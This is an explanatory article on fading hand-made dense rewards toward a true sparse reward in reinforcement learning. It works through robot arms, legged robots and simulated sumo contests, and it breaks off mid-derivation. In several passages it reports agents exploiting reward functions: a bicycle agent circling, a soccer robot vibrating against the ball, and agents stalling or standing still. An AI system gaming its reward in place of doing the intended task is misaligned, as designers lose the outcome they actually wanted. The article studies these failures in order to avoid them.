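# Fading out shaped rewards in reinforcement learning: from a dense training reward to the true sparse one

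## Sparse rewards, dense rewards and what fading means

Fading a shaped reward, also called annealing, is a training practice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The designer first trains the program on a hand-made score that gives feedback at every moment, then gradually reduces the weight of that score, usually to zero, so that training ends on the signal that defines success at the task. Researchers use the practice for walking robots, robot arms and agents in simulated contests. Early in training, success is so rare that the program has almost nothing to learn from without the hand-made score. But if that score stays in place permanently, it can teach the program something other than the task.

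### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The learner is called the agent. At each time step it observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot arm, the angles of its joints and the position of nearby objects), takes an action (a command to the motors) and receives a reward, a single number. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. An episode is one run, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit.

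The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, not merely at the next step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, defines the return from time t as

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. Murphy also gives a rule of thumb: γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to an agent that expects to go on for about T steps. A robot that receives 20 commands a second and trains with γ at 0.99 therefore looks about 100 steps, or five seconds, ahead.

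Returns are noisy, since the same action can precede good luck or bad. Many methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows from each state. The policy is then the "actor", and the pair make up an actor-critic method. A common rule for training the critic is

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate for the current state, s′ is the next state and η is a small step size. The bracket measures how far the outcome differed from that estimate. It is the reward received plus the estimated value of s′, minus the estimated value of s. When the bracket is positive, things went better than expected, so the critic raises its estimate for s and an actor-critic method makes the action taken there more probable.

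Methods also differ in which data they can learn from. An on-policy method, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns only from actions that the current policy has just taken, and then discards the data. An off-policy method, such as soft actor-critic, can learn from the actions of any policy, including its own earlier versions and human demonstrators. It can therefore store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. Each stored step includes a reward, so if the designer lowers the weight of one part of the reward halfway through training, an off-policy method keeps learning from old steps at the old weight unless the software recomputes their rewards. An on-policy method uses the new reward at once, although its critic's estimates are at first still based on the old one.

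### One task, two rewards

robosuite, a simulation library for robot manipulation, includes a task in which a robot arm has to lift a cube off a table, with a choice of a sparse or a dense reward. The sparse reward is 2.25 at every step where the cube is in the air and zero at every other step. (These are the unscaled values. By default, robosuite rescales the reward so that its maximum is 1.) An episode lasts 1,000 steps at 20 commands a second, or 50 seconds.

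This lifting signal is the true reward because it defines success at the task. It is also a sparse reward, which means the agent receives it only when it achieves the task or a large part of it. This makes learning difficult, because an untrained agent almost never earns the reward.

An untrained policy sends roughly random commands to the motors. To earn any reward, it must lower the gripper over the cube with the fingers open, close them in the right place, and raise the arm without losing hold. Random commands hardly ever produce that sequence. If thousands of episodes pass without a lift, every reward is zero. If the critic also started at zero, the bracket in its training rule is 0 + γ·0 − 0 = 0, so the critic does not change. The policy also has no reason to prefer one action to another, since every action led to the same return, whether the arm brushed against the cube or moved nowhere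 near it.

The other version is a dense reward, which gives feedback at every step. robosuite adds up three components: between 0 and 1 for bringing the arm close to the cube, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1 for lifting it. The total for a lifted cube is again 2.25. Moving the gripper a few centimetres nearer to the cube now raises the reward slightly, so the critic has differences to learn from in the first episode. Once the arm has learned to hover at the cube, accidental grasps become common, and lifting a grasped cube takes little further movement. The reaching and grasping components are shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide learning but are not themselves the goal.

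Shaping can speed up learning even in a small problem such as cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart along a track to swing a pole upright and keep it there. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a re-examination of that benchmark, compared training with and without shaping. With shaping, the agent had proper policies by episode 70. Without it, the agent took many episodes to first find the goal area, and only then began to improve. But *NFQ2.0* also warns that shaping can affect the quality of the final policy in unwanted ways, and that a plain formulation without shaping is most appropriate if the designer's real aim is to reach the upright position as fast as possible. So the best reward for learning may differ from the best reward for judging the result, and fading is an attempt to use each when it is useful.

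### Two exploits

A dense reward is given for something other than completing the task, and an agent that maximises reward will do whatever earns the most. An exploit is behaviour that earns a lot of shaping reward without achieving the task. Two old examples appear often in the literature.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then to drive it to a goal. Their first reward function rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise moving away from it. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it gained reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Circling also helped it avoid falling over, since a bicycle is very stable on circles of a certain size. Some retellings, including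 *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), place the circles near the goal, but in the original account they are around the start, so the agent had made no lasting progress.

The other example is a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball. According to Forbes and colleagues, who credit the story to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. If each contact earns a reward, a rapid series of tiny contacts earns more than a run up the field. The story is an anecdote without details of the training, so it illustrates the failure but is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The bicycle case is better documented, because the people who ran the experiment described both the faulty reward and the resulting behaviour.

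Rewarding an agent for getting near a ball does not have to end this way. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, built a simulated soccer team for the 1998 RoboCup competition and also gave credit for approaching and kicking the ball. They used genetic programming, which breeds programs by selection, rather than reinforcement learning, but they faced the same scoring problem. They ranked the terms. Getting near the ball counted on a scale of thousandths, kicking it on a scale of hundredths, and so on up through goals to winning the match, so that each term outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Once a team could score goals, they wrote, none of the other factors had any appreciable effect. The shaping terms lost their influence without anyone reducing their weights. The team finished in the middle of the rankings, with one win, one loss and one draw.

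Such a ranking is easy to arrange when each match produces one final score, because the credit for kicking is limited. It is harder when the agent receives a reward at every step, because small rewards add up over an episode, and a thousand of them can exceed one large reward for success.

### Three ways to remove the shaping reward

In Forbes and colleagues' formulation, a shaped agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of R + F, where R is the true reward and F is the shaping reward. Fading multiplies F by a weight that changes during training, following a rule called the schedule. Below, r_true stands for R, r_shape for F and t for the amount of training so far.

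In an additive fade the true reward keeps its full weight throughout, while the weight β(t) of the shaping reward falls to zero:

r = r_true + β(t) · r_shape

In a crossfade the shaping weight α(t) falls from 1 to 0 and the weight of the true reward rises by the same amount:

r = α(t) · r_shape + (1 − α(t)) · r_true

In a hard switch the designer replaces the dense reward with the sparse one at a single moment, T:

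r = r_dense when t < T, and r = r_true from then on

Robosuite's lifting task shows how the two gradual forms differ. In this example, the reaching and grasping components are the shaping reward, which is at most 1.25 per step, and the sparse 2.25 for a lift is the true reward. The table gives the reward per step for an arm that grips the cube but leaves it on the tabletop, and for an arm that holds it in the air. The example uses robosuite's reward values, but the library does not provide this schedule.

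| Shaping weight | Additive: gripping | Additive: lifting | Crossfade: gripping | Crossfade: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.875 | 0.625 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

Under the additive fade, lifting always gives 2.25 more reward than gripping. Under the crossfade, lifting gives no extra reward until its weight begins to change, so training doesn't encourage lifting before then. A designer can avoid this by including a lifting term in the dense reward, as robosuite does.

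A little algebra connects the two forms. Dividing every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. Dividing the crossfade by 1 − α gives

r_true + [ α / (1 − α) ] · r_shape

which is an additive fade with β = α/(1 − α). A crossfade at α = 0.5 therefore favours the same policy as an additive fade at β = 1. At α = 0.9 the equivalent β is 9, and at α = 0.1 it is about 0.11. A crossfade that moves in a straight line from 1 to 0 thus spends half its length at shaping weights that an additive fade starting from 1 never reaches. The two still differ in the size of the rewards, and so in how far the critic's estimates have to move along the way.

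Forbes and colleagues describe PIES, an additive fade by Behboudian and colleagues that lowers the coefficient of the shaping reward step by step until it reaches zero. They accept that this preserves the best policy for the true reward. Their reservation is that it does so by removing the shaping for part of the training, so the designer has to trade the help shaping gives against the harm it does.

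### The crossover weight

In the table, gripping the cube never earns more reward than lifting it. Now suppose, again as an illustration, that the episode ends as soon as the cube leaves the table, so the arm collects the 2.25 for lifting only once. At full shaping weight, an arm that grips the cube without lifting it earns 1.25 at every step. Its total passes 2.25 after two steps and can reach 1,250 over 1,000 steps, so the best policy under this reward is never to lift the cube.

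As the shaping weight falls, gripping earns less while the lift still earns 2.25. The weight at which the two policies earn the same is the crossover weight. Above it, exploiting the dense reward is the correct response to the reward the designer has set, and further training only makes the agent better at the exploit. Below it, doing the task earns more, but the agent can discover this only if it sometimes tries to lift. The crossover weight is very low in this example because gripping collects many small rewards and lifting collects one large one. A fade that looks nearly complete on a chart may not have reached the crossover weight yet, whereas a hard switch passes it in a single step.

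### The open questions and the four positions

Whether fading works depends on whether the early reward has a lasting effect on the agent's behaviour. If the agent has learned to grip and wait, that behaviour may continue after its reward is gone (researchers call this persistence), or training on the true reward may remove it. The designer must also choose a schedule. The weight on the shaped reward can depend on the number of training steps or on a trigger, meaning a measured condition, such as a success rate, that starts or ends the fade. The designer can reduce the weight slowly or all at once.

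Researchers use dense rewards in four ways. Some fade them, training on the dense reward first and then removing it so that the last stage of training optimises the true reward alone. Others use potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score of the state and leaves the best policy unchanged, so the extra reward never has to be removed. A third group keeps a shaping reward and adjusts its weight according to the agent's measured performance at the task. A fourth starts with the sparse reward and adds the dense one later.

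## The case for fading: simulated contests and legged robots

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest early case for fading. Bansal and colleagues put pairs of agents into a simulated 3D arena and rewarded them for beating each other. As both agents improve, the task gets harder without any change to the arena. But an untrained agent cannot stand or walk, so it almost never wins by chance. A designer could write a detailed reward for every useful move, but would then lose the benefit of having the agents learn from their opponents. Bansal and colleagues instead used a simple dense reward for basic motor skills at the start of training and faded it out.

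### Four contests

The experiments used two bodies, a humanoid with 17 motorised joints and a four-legged "ant" with 8, both trained with PPO. Generally, the winner received +1,000 at the end of the match and the loser −1,000.

| Contest | Outcome reward | Dense reward, besides effort, impacts and standing |
|---|---|---|
| Run to goal | First to reach a goal behind the opponent wins; both get −1,000 if neither arrives | Forward speed, minus distance to the goal |
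| You shall not pass | The runner must get past a blocker; a successful blocker gets +1,000 if still standing, 0 if not | Runner: as in run to goal. Blocker: the runner's distance from the goal |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or out of the ring; both get −1,000 for a draw | Minus the distance from the centre of the ring |
| Kick and defend | The kicker must get a ball past a defender, who earns up to 1,000 extra for touching the ball and staying upright | Kicker: forward speed, minus its distance to the ball and the ball's distance to the goal. Defender: the ball's distance from the goal |

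Every dense reward also subtracted small penalties for motor effort and hard impacts, and added a bonus for standing. The humanoid got +5 at each step when its body was at least 1 unit above the ground and −5 at any other step. For the ant, the values were +1 and −1. Bansal and colleagues took these terms from earlier work on walking and did not tune their weights.

The dense reward for sumo doesn't depend on the opponent, so an agent could earn all of it alone in the ring. But staying upright also affects the outcome, because a sumo wrestler who falls loses. The agent therefore still has an incentive to stay upright after the dense reward is faded out.

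### The fade and its control

The reward shifted gradually from the dense reward to the outcome reward, which arrived only on the last step of a match. The shaping weight α fell linearly from 1 to 0 over 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for kick and defend. Each iteration used 409,600 samples, so the shorter fade lasted about 205 million steps. Bansal and colleagues put the dense phase at 10 to 15% of a typical run, which implies runs of roughly 3,300 to 5,000 iterations. After that, the agents trained only on the outcome reward. They played against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, because when they played against the newest version, one agent tended to get ahead early and the other never recovered.

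Trained this way, humanoids learned to knock opponents over with their heads, duck under a blocker's raised arms and feint before a kick. The dense reward had no term for any of these moves. Bansal and colleagues also exposed a sumo agent to simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training. At the weakest force they tried, it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk.

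In a control experiment, agents received the sum of the dense reward and the outcome reward throughout training. At intervals during training, they played 800 games against agents whose dense reward had been faded out, in both sumo and kick and defend. The faded agents won more games in both contests. In sumo, the agents that kept the dense reward only learned to stand and move towards the centre of the arena. In kick and defend, the defender learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which a defender from the faded group stopped easily. Training with the permanent dense reward also took more samples.

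This is good evidence that keeping the dense reward at full weight did harm, but weaker evidence for fading it slowly, because the control has no fade. Bansal and colleagues did not try a hard switch at, say, iteration 250, which might have done as well.

### Why standing still paid: a worked example

A short calculation shows why the sumo agents had so little reason to fight. It is an illustration that uses Bansal and colleagues' reward values and discount factor of 0.995, but they did not publish it. It assumes that a match lasts at most 500 steps, that a humanoid that attacks settles the match at step 100, and that one that only stands draws at the time limit. It ignores every dense term except the +5 for standing.

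An agent that stands for 500 steps collects:

standing bonus: 5 × (1 − 0.995^500) / 0.005 = 918

draw penalty: −1,000 × 0.995^500 = −82

total: 836 to 837, depending on rounding

An agent that attacks collects:

standing bonus: 5 × (1 − 0.995^100) / 0.005 = 394

outcome: +1,000 or −1,000, times 0.995^100 = +606 or −606

If the attacker wins with probability p, its expected total is 394 + 606 × (2p − 1). This exceeds the 837 it would get by standing still only if p is above about 87%. An agent with an 80% chance of winning therefore has a higher expected total if it stands still.

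Without the dense reward, standing is worth −82 and attacking is worth 606 × (2p − 1), so attacking is better when p is above about 43%. The threshold is below one half because a draw has the same penalty as a defeat but comes 400 steps later, so discounting reduces the penalty to 82 instead of 606. Even the true reward therefore gives a weak fighter some reason to stall.

In the crossfade, compare standing with an attack that is certain to win. The attack pays more when

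394α + 606(1 − α) > 918α − 82(1 − α)

which gives 688(1 − α) > 524α, or α below about 0.57. This is the crossover weight for a perfect fighter. Weaker fighters have to wait longer:

| Shaping weight α | Iteration of the 500-iteration fade | Chance of winning needed for attack to beat standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 216 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 250 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 375 | 58% |
| 0.13 | 433 | 50% |
| 0 | 500 | 43% |

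The control group's sum of the two rewards is equivalent to a fade that stopped halfway, at α = 0.5. Two equally strong agents each win about half their decided matches, so on these figures fighting becomes worthwhile for them only in about the last 70 iterations of the fade.

Including motor penalties in the calculation would make standing even more worthwhile. An opponent that attacks would make it less worthwhile, since the agent could no longer count on 500 undisturbed steps. The size of the standing bonus matters most. The ant earns only +1 per step for standing, and the same calculation with the dense reward kept gives it a threshold of about 52% instead of 87%.

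### CompetEvo

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, used the same crossfade in run to goal and sumo for agents whose limbs grow longer or thicker during training. They first trained the agents for about 100 epochs on basic skills, such as moving fast in the right direction while using little energy. Without this warm-up, an eight-legged "spider" could learn to avoid the fight in run to goal by jumping over its opponent.

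After that, the dense weight fell linearly to zero over 1,000 epochs. This took all of training for run to goal and half of it for sumo, compared with 10 to 15% for Bansal and colleagues. But at 50,000 samples per epoch, the fade lasted only about 50 million steps, a quarter as many as theirs. Huang and colleagues compared changing bodies with fixed ones and did not test fading against any alternative, so their results don't show whether fading over a much larger share of training was better or worse.

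### Reaching a target on four legs

Walking robots raise the problem without an opponent. The usual way to train one is to command a speed and reward the robot at every step for matching it. A robot that is about to jump over a gap needs to change speed, though, and then loses reward for doing so. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, gave the four-legged robot ANYmal a target between 1 and 5 metres away and six seconds to get there. The task reward was

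1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target, and it counted only during the final second. How the robot spent the first five seconds was its own business, apart from penalties for things like high torques, collisions and jerky commands.

To help the robot find such a late reward, Rudin and colleagues added a bonus equal to the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of the target. The bonus is 1 for moving straight at the target and −1 for moving directly away, regardless of speed. The training software dropped it once the task reward reached 50% of its maximum, which is what a robot earns by spending the last second 1 metre from the target. This makes it an additive shaping reward with a trigger and a hard drop to zero. The drop came after a few of the 2,000 training iterations. Rudin and colleagues removed the bonus so that it would not constrain the final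 behaviour. For instance, a robot that has to walk around a tall obstacle must turn away from its target for a while, and the bonus would penalize that.

Rudin and colleagues then measured the hardest terrain that each of three policies could cross with a 95% success rate. One policy tracked a commanded speed. Another received the position reward at every step, so it had a permanent dense reward for being close to the target. The third received the position reward only in the final second.

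| Terrain | Speed tracking | Position reward at every step | Position reward in the final second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles to walk around, length | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

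The final-second reward performed best on every terrain, although the test, if anything, favoured speed tracking, since a speed-tracking robot passed even if it crashed after covering 4 metres. The policy that received the position reward at every step did not handle obstacles of any size reliably. Rewarding an agent for every moment spent near the target encourages it to get there as fast as possible by the shortest path, which works badly when something is in the way. Rudin and colleagues did no further tuning for the every-step version, which weakens the comparison.

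The table compares three task rewards, so it does not directly test whether dropping a shaping reward helps. That would take two sets of runs that differ only in whether the direction bonus is removed, and Rudin and colleagues report no such test. Their follow-up work seems to lack one too. Zhang, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Locomotion on Risky Terrains*, reused the bonus to train ANYmal on stepping stones and narrow beams. Their ablations, experiments that take out one ingredient at a time, covered the position-based task, the terrain curriculum, a curiosity reward and a data-augmentation trick, but not the bonus. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) also lists the bonus among its rewards, at a weight of 1 against 10 for reaching the target position, but its ablation concerns the navigation module. The argument that a permanent direction bonus would hold the robot back is plausible,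 and the failure of the every-step position reward supports it indirectly.

### The penalty that had to stay

Rudin and colleagues also had a dense term they could not remove. Their robots learned to wait, then sprint for the target at the last moment. This happened because walking incurs more penalties than standing, discounting makes later penalties count for less, and the reward at the end is the same whenever the robot walks. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 commands a second (figures chosen here for illustration), a penalty delayed by four seconds keeps only 13% of its weight. The sumo agent prefers a late draw to an early defeat for the same reason.

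Their remedy was a penalty of −1 whenever the robot moved at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. The direction bonus helped the robot discover the task, so it was no longer needed once the robot could do it. The stalling penalty corrects a flaw in the objective itself, which remains as long as rewards are discounted. If the penalty faded out, waiting would become the best policy again.

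Ending on a sparse reward also made training less stable. The reward was harder for the critic to predict because it came only at the end of an episode, and only if the robot had not fallen. Training sometimes failed when only the random seed changed. Rudin and colleagues doubled the number of steps each simulated robot took per update, cut episodes from 20 seconds to 6, and changed how the critic treats the end of an episode. They describe training as more stable after these changes, but still list instability as a drawback of the method.

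### How researchers train contestants now

Recent work on contests has mostly kept Bansal and colleagues' order of teaching motor skills before winning, but has replaced the gradual fade with separate stages. Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025), in *HARL-A*, built a set of contests for mixed teams of walking and wheeled robots. In their sumo task, a walking robot first learns to reach a point and then to push a block out of the ring, with a dense reward for each. It then faces opponents and is rewarded only for the result of the match, with a penalty if time runs out. Each stage starts from the network trained in the previous one. After this hard switch to the match result, the reported win rates against a fixed baseline rise over training, but Peterson and colleagues did not compare the switch with a gradual fade.

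Humanoid fighters often learn their motor skills from recordings of people. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded professional boxers, trained a simulated humanoid to copy about 30 minutes of motion, and compressed the skills into a small network that turns simple commands into physically sound movement. The fighter then practised against an opponent that stood still, and later against other learning fighters. Because the fighter chooses among movements that already keep it upright, the later stages do not need a reward for standing.

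*Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) takes this furthest. Its two fighters start from pretrained motion skills and receive reward only for hits and knockdowns. The paper compares them with policies trained on the kind of dense reward common in earlier work, which rewarded facing the opponent, staying close, moving at speed and making contact. Those policies often ended with both agents standing close together without a proper strike, much like Bansal and colleagues' control group. This evidence is a description of behaviour, not a measured win rate.

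Some contests may not need a dense reward. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that reached superhuman play on the win/loss reward alone, although its games against itself last about 730 turns. In a smaller test with four runs per reward, adding a shaping reward sped up learning, but the advantage shrank with more training. Agents with shaping led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours, enough to win about 70% of games. After 48 hours they led by 90 points, or about 63%, and the best run without shaping had overtaken two of the four runs with it. The result does not carry over directly to a humanoid that falls over within a few steps, because a game like this has no body to keep upright.

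Soccer is the exception to the trend, as researchers often leave the dense reward in place. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) combines rewards for goals with dense ones for moving the ball forward, avoiding collisions and staying on the field, and does not mention fading them out. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) adds potential-based rewards for approaching the ball and moving it towards the goal, which do not need to be faded out.

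### How researchers train walking robots now

In locomotion, the standard approach is a fixed sum of dense terms. Isaac Lab, a widely used robot simulator, comes with ready-made walking tasks, and *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) is typical in using them with their default reward weights. The robot earns reward at every step for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, while smaller terms reward lifting its feet and penalize sudden joint movements. The true reward in these tasks is itself dense, so there is no sparse reward to fade towards. Designers do change weights during training, but by raising penalties rather than fading rewards out.

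Robots that have to reach a place are closer to Rudin and colleagues' setting, and work on them has used the direction bonus inconsistently. *Parkour in the Wild* (Rudin, He and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, merged nine separately trained skills into one policy and then trained that policy further. The reward list for this last stage still has the penalty for waiting but no direction bonus. By then the robot could already cross the terrain, so it no longer needed a hint about which way to go.

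*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) gives its reward for moving towards the goal a constant weight and doesn't mention removing it. This reward is much more forgiving than the 2022 bonus, because the robot gets the full amount for any heading within 60 degrees of the goal at any speed from 0.3 to 2 metres per second, and keeps getting it after arriving. The robot therefore gains nothing by dawdling on the way, which removes the usual reason for an exploit. The position reward is also worth five times as much per second during the last four seconds of an episode. Instead of a stalling penalty, the episode ends early, with a penalty, if the robot has moved less than half a metre in five seconds while still far from its goal. Other recent work still penalises stalling directly, including *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), in which a legged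 robot explores mazes.

*APEX* (2026), on humanoids that climb high platforms, addresses the tendency to rush by changing what the dense reward measures. The software records the robot's best progress so far in the episode and checks at every step whether the robot has beaten it. The size of the improvement doesn't matter, so going faster earns nothing extra per step. The stated reason for using a dense reward is that a reward given only at the end would be too sparse for the robot to discover a workable sequence of contacts.

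Gradual fading is still used in locomotion, in more specialised work. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk with less energy. Early in training they tilted simulated gravity by up to 5 degrees, so the robot walked on flat ground as if downhill. They also added reward terms that discouraged adding energy through the motors and encouraged steady progress in the commanded direction. In the version for walking in all directions, the tilt and the extra terms stayed at full strength for about 150 of 360 units of training, fell linearly to zero over the next 50, and were absent for the remaining 44% of training. The ordinary walking reward stayed on throughout, so this is an additive fade towards a true reward that is itself dense.

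They tested five variants of forward walking with five random seeds each, and took all measurements after the extra reward terms were gone. The full method cut the energy used per unit of weight and distance by 6.8% at 0.5 metres per second, 9.7% at 1 metre per second and 15.2% at 2 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the extra reward terms without the tilt cut it by 5.9%. The robots therefore kept walking more efficiently after the reward for doing so had disappeared. On the physical robot the reduction was 4.5%, which is within the variation between trials, or 16.3% when training also included a permanent reward for resembling recorded human walking. The experiment shows that faded guidance can help, but not whether permanent guidance would have helped more or less, because none of the five variants kept the extra terms to the end.

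Fading also remains textbook advice. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) suggests using distance to the goal as a dense reward early on and tapering it as the policy learns the final objective. It recommends keeping the final objective visible during training and warns that abrupt or unmonitored changes can shift the critic's targets and lead to exploits. The staged contests above change the reward abruptly and still produce capable fighters, though each teaches the agent motor skills first.

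## The case for fading: robot arms

Measurement error is another reason to remove a dense reward when training a physical robot arm. This error hardly arises in simulated contests, where the exact position of every object is available. A physical arm has to estimate positions from its sensors, so a reward based on distance includes the errors in those estimates. A sparse reward needs only a check on whether the task is done, which is often easier to get right. An arm might therefore learn the rough movement from the dense reward, then the exact movement from the sparse one.

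### Switching away from a noisy reward

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, tested this idea under the name Dense2Sparse. They simulated a seven-joint arm in robosuite and trained it to touch a 5 cm block in one task and lift it in another. An image-recognition network estimated the block's position from a single fixed camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. The policy used this estimate to find the block, and the training software used it to calculate the dense reward.

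For the reaching task, the dense reward at each step was

1 − tanh(10d)

where d is the estimated distance in metres between gripper and block. Within 3 cm the reward was a flat 1. The sparse reward was 1 for touching the block and 0 otherwise. After a set number of episodes, the software switched from the dense reward to the sparse one. Luo and colleagues trained with TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method, and ran each version with three random seeds. They scored the finished policies with the dense reward, calculated from the block's true position, over episodes of 200 steps.

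They then repeated the training with the camera turned by 5 and by 10 degrees, which made the position estimates much worse. The table gives the approximate final score per episode.

| Camera turned by | Sparse reward only | Dense reward only | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 120 | 165 | 175 |
| 5° | 80 | 155 | 175 |
| 10° | 55 | 105 | 175 |

With the camera in place, reaching was easy, and even the sparse reward alone produced 95% success. Its success rate fell to 50% when the camera was off by 5 degrees and to 33% at 10 degrees, while the switched policies stayed at about 100% throughout.

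The dense reward misleads the arm when the estimate of the block's position is wrong. Suppose the estimate is 1.4 cm to the right of the block's true centre. A gripper 2 cm to the left of the true centre then appears to be 3.4 cm away and earns 0.67, while a gripper 4 cm to the right appears to be 2.6 cm away and earns the full 1. Training on this reward makes the arm better at reaching for the wrong spot. The simulator registers a touch correctly wherever the camera points, so switching to the sparse reward removes this error from the reward. The policy's observations still contain the error, which probably explains why the sparse reward alone did so badly with a turned camera. An arm that has already learned to get close will touch the block often, and can learn to correct for a constant offset.

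The switch therefore removed a measurement error, whereas fading in the contests of Bansal and colleagues removed an incentive to stand still. In another control that supports this reading, Luo and colleagues trained a policy on a dense reward calculated from the true position and never removed it. This policy scored slightly higher than the switched policy in reaching and about the same in lifting, so keeping an accurate dense reward did no harm.

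The gain was larger for lifting. The sparse reward alone led to 60% success, the dense reward alone to 65%, and switching from dense to sparse to 99%. Results for the two single-reward versions varied widely between seeds, so with only three seeds their averages are rough. The "sparse" lifting reward still gave the arm intermediate feedback after the switch, with 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. It gave more for a grasp than the dense reward, which gave 1. The experiment shows the benefit of replacing an estimated distance with reliable events, but it is weaker evidence for ending on a reward for success alone.

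Luo and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, arguing that methods for transferring policies to physical robots were mature enough to make a real test unnecessary. They did not compare the hard switch with a gradual fade, which would have changed the critic's targets less abruptly.

### Fading out imitation

Recorded human movements are another source of inaccurate guidance. In *EaDex*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of simulated robot hands to open a box, a waffle iron and a mixer. They recorded a person's hands with one depth camera, which is cheap but noisy, and converted the recordings into movements for three designs of robot hand. Two reward terms encouraged imitation, one for matching the recorded pose and one for issuing similar commands. Two more rewarded the robot for moving the object along its target path and making suitable contact with it.

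The software reduced the imitation weights in steps, multiplying them by a factor below 1 whenever the average contact reward and the average episode length had both passed a threshold. Enough training also had to have gone by since the start and since the last reduction. The idea is that a robot that reliably holds the object no longer needs to copy the person. The weights had a lower limit, and the other two terms stayed, so the reward was still dense at the end of training.

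With the same recordings, reward terms and training budget, fading the imitation weights instead of keeping them fixed raised the average success rate over the nine combinations of hand and object from 23.5% to 36.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the recordings, which a robot with fixed weights has to keep copying. But they also reported gains with a higher-quality set of recordings: from 9.0% to 57.9% on a ketchup bottle, from 9.1% to 23.0% on a waffle iron and from 28.1% to 35.1% on a mixer. This comparison is weaker because they took the unfaded figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning that method, and the ketchup result varied by 28 points between seeds. If these gains hold, noise is not the whole explanation, and another reason may be that a human hand is a poor model for a robot hand of a different shape, even when the recording is accurate.

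*Dex4D* (2026), a method for training robot hands, abruptly removes part of a hand-designed reward during training. It penalizes the robot in proportion to the distance of its fingers and palm from the object, then drops the weight of these penalties from 1 to 0 halfway through 50,000 training steps. The reward for moving the object towards its goal stays, but it counts only while the hand is touching the object, so the robot must still keep contact to earn it. The schedule doesn't isolate the effect of the drop, because at the same moment training moves from bottles to all objects, the control rate falls from 30 to 5 commands a second, and the penalty on large actions rises fivefold.

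### Learned progress rewards

A hand-made distance reward needs a formula for each task and a way to measure the quantities in it. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, can instead estimate the robot's progress from the camera image and the written instruction. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reports that researchers first used such models to recognise whether a task was complete, and later to estimate progress at every step. Progress models usually need large robot datasets, many examples of failure, or a training run of their own. The paper's method goes back to detecting only success, with a model that was not trained for that purpose.

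Learned progress estimates can also be wrong in the same way as Luo and colleagues' camera. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to output a progress score between 0 and 1, using about 27,000 episodes that included deliberately caused collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects. The model's average error was 0.081 over the whole test set, far lower than that of the other models tested, but 0.259 on recordings from DROID, a dataset of real robots. An error of a quarter of the scale can rank a worse state above a better one.

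Even a perfect estimate can create an exploit, depending on how the designer turns it into a reward. Suppose Φ is the progress estimate for the current state and Φ′ the estimate for the next one. Rewarding the plain increase, Φ′ − Φ, seems harmless, but

Φ′ − Φ = (γΦ′ − Φ) + (1 − γ)Φ′

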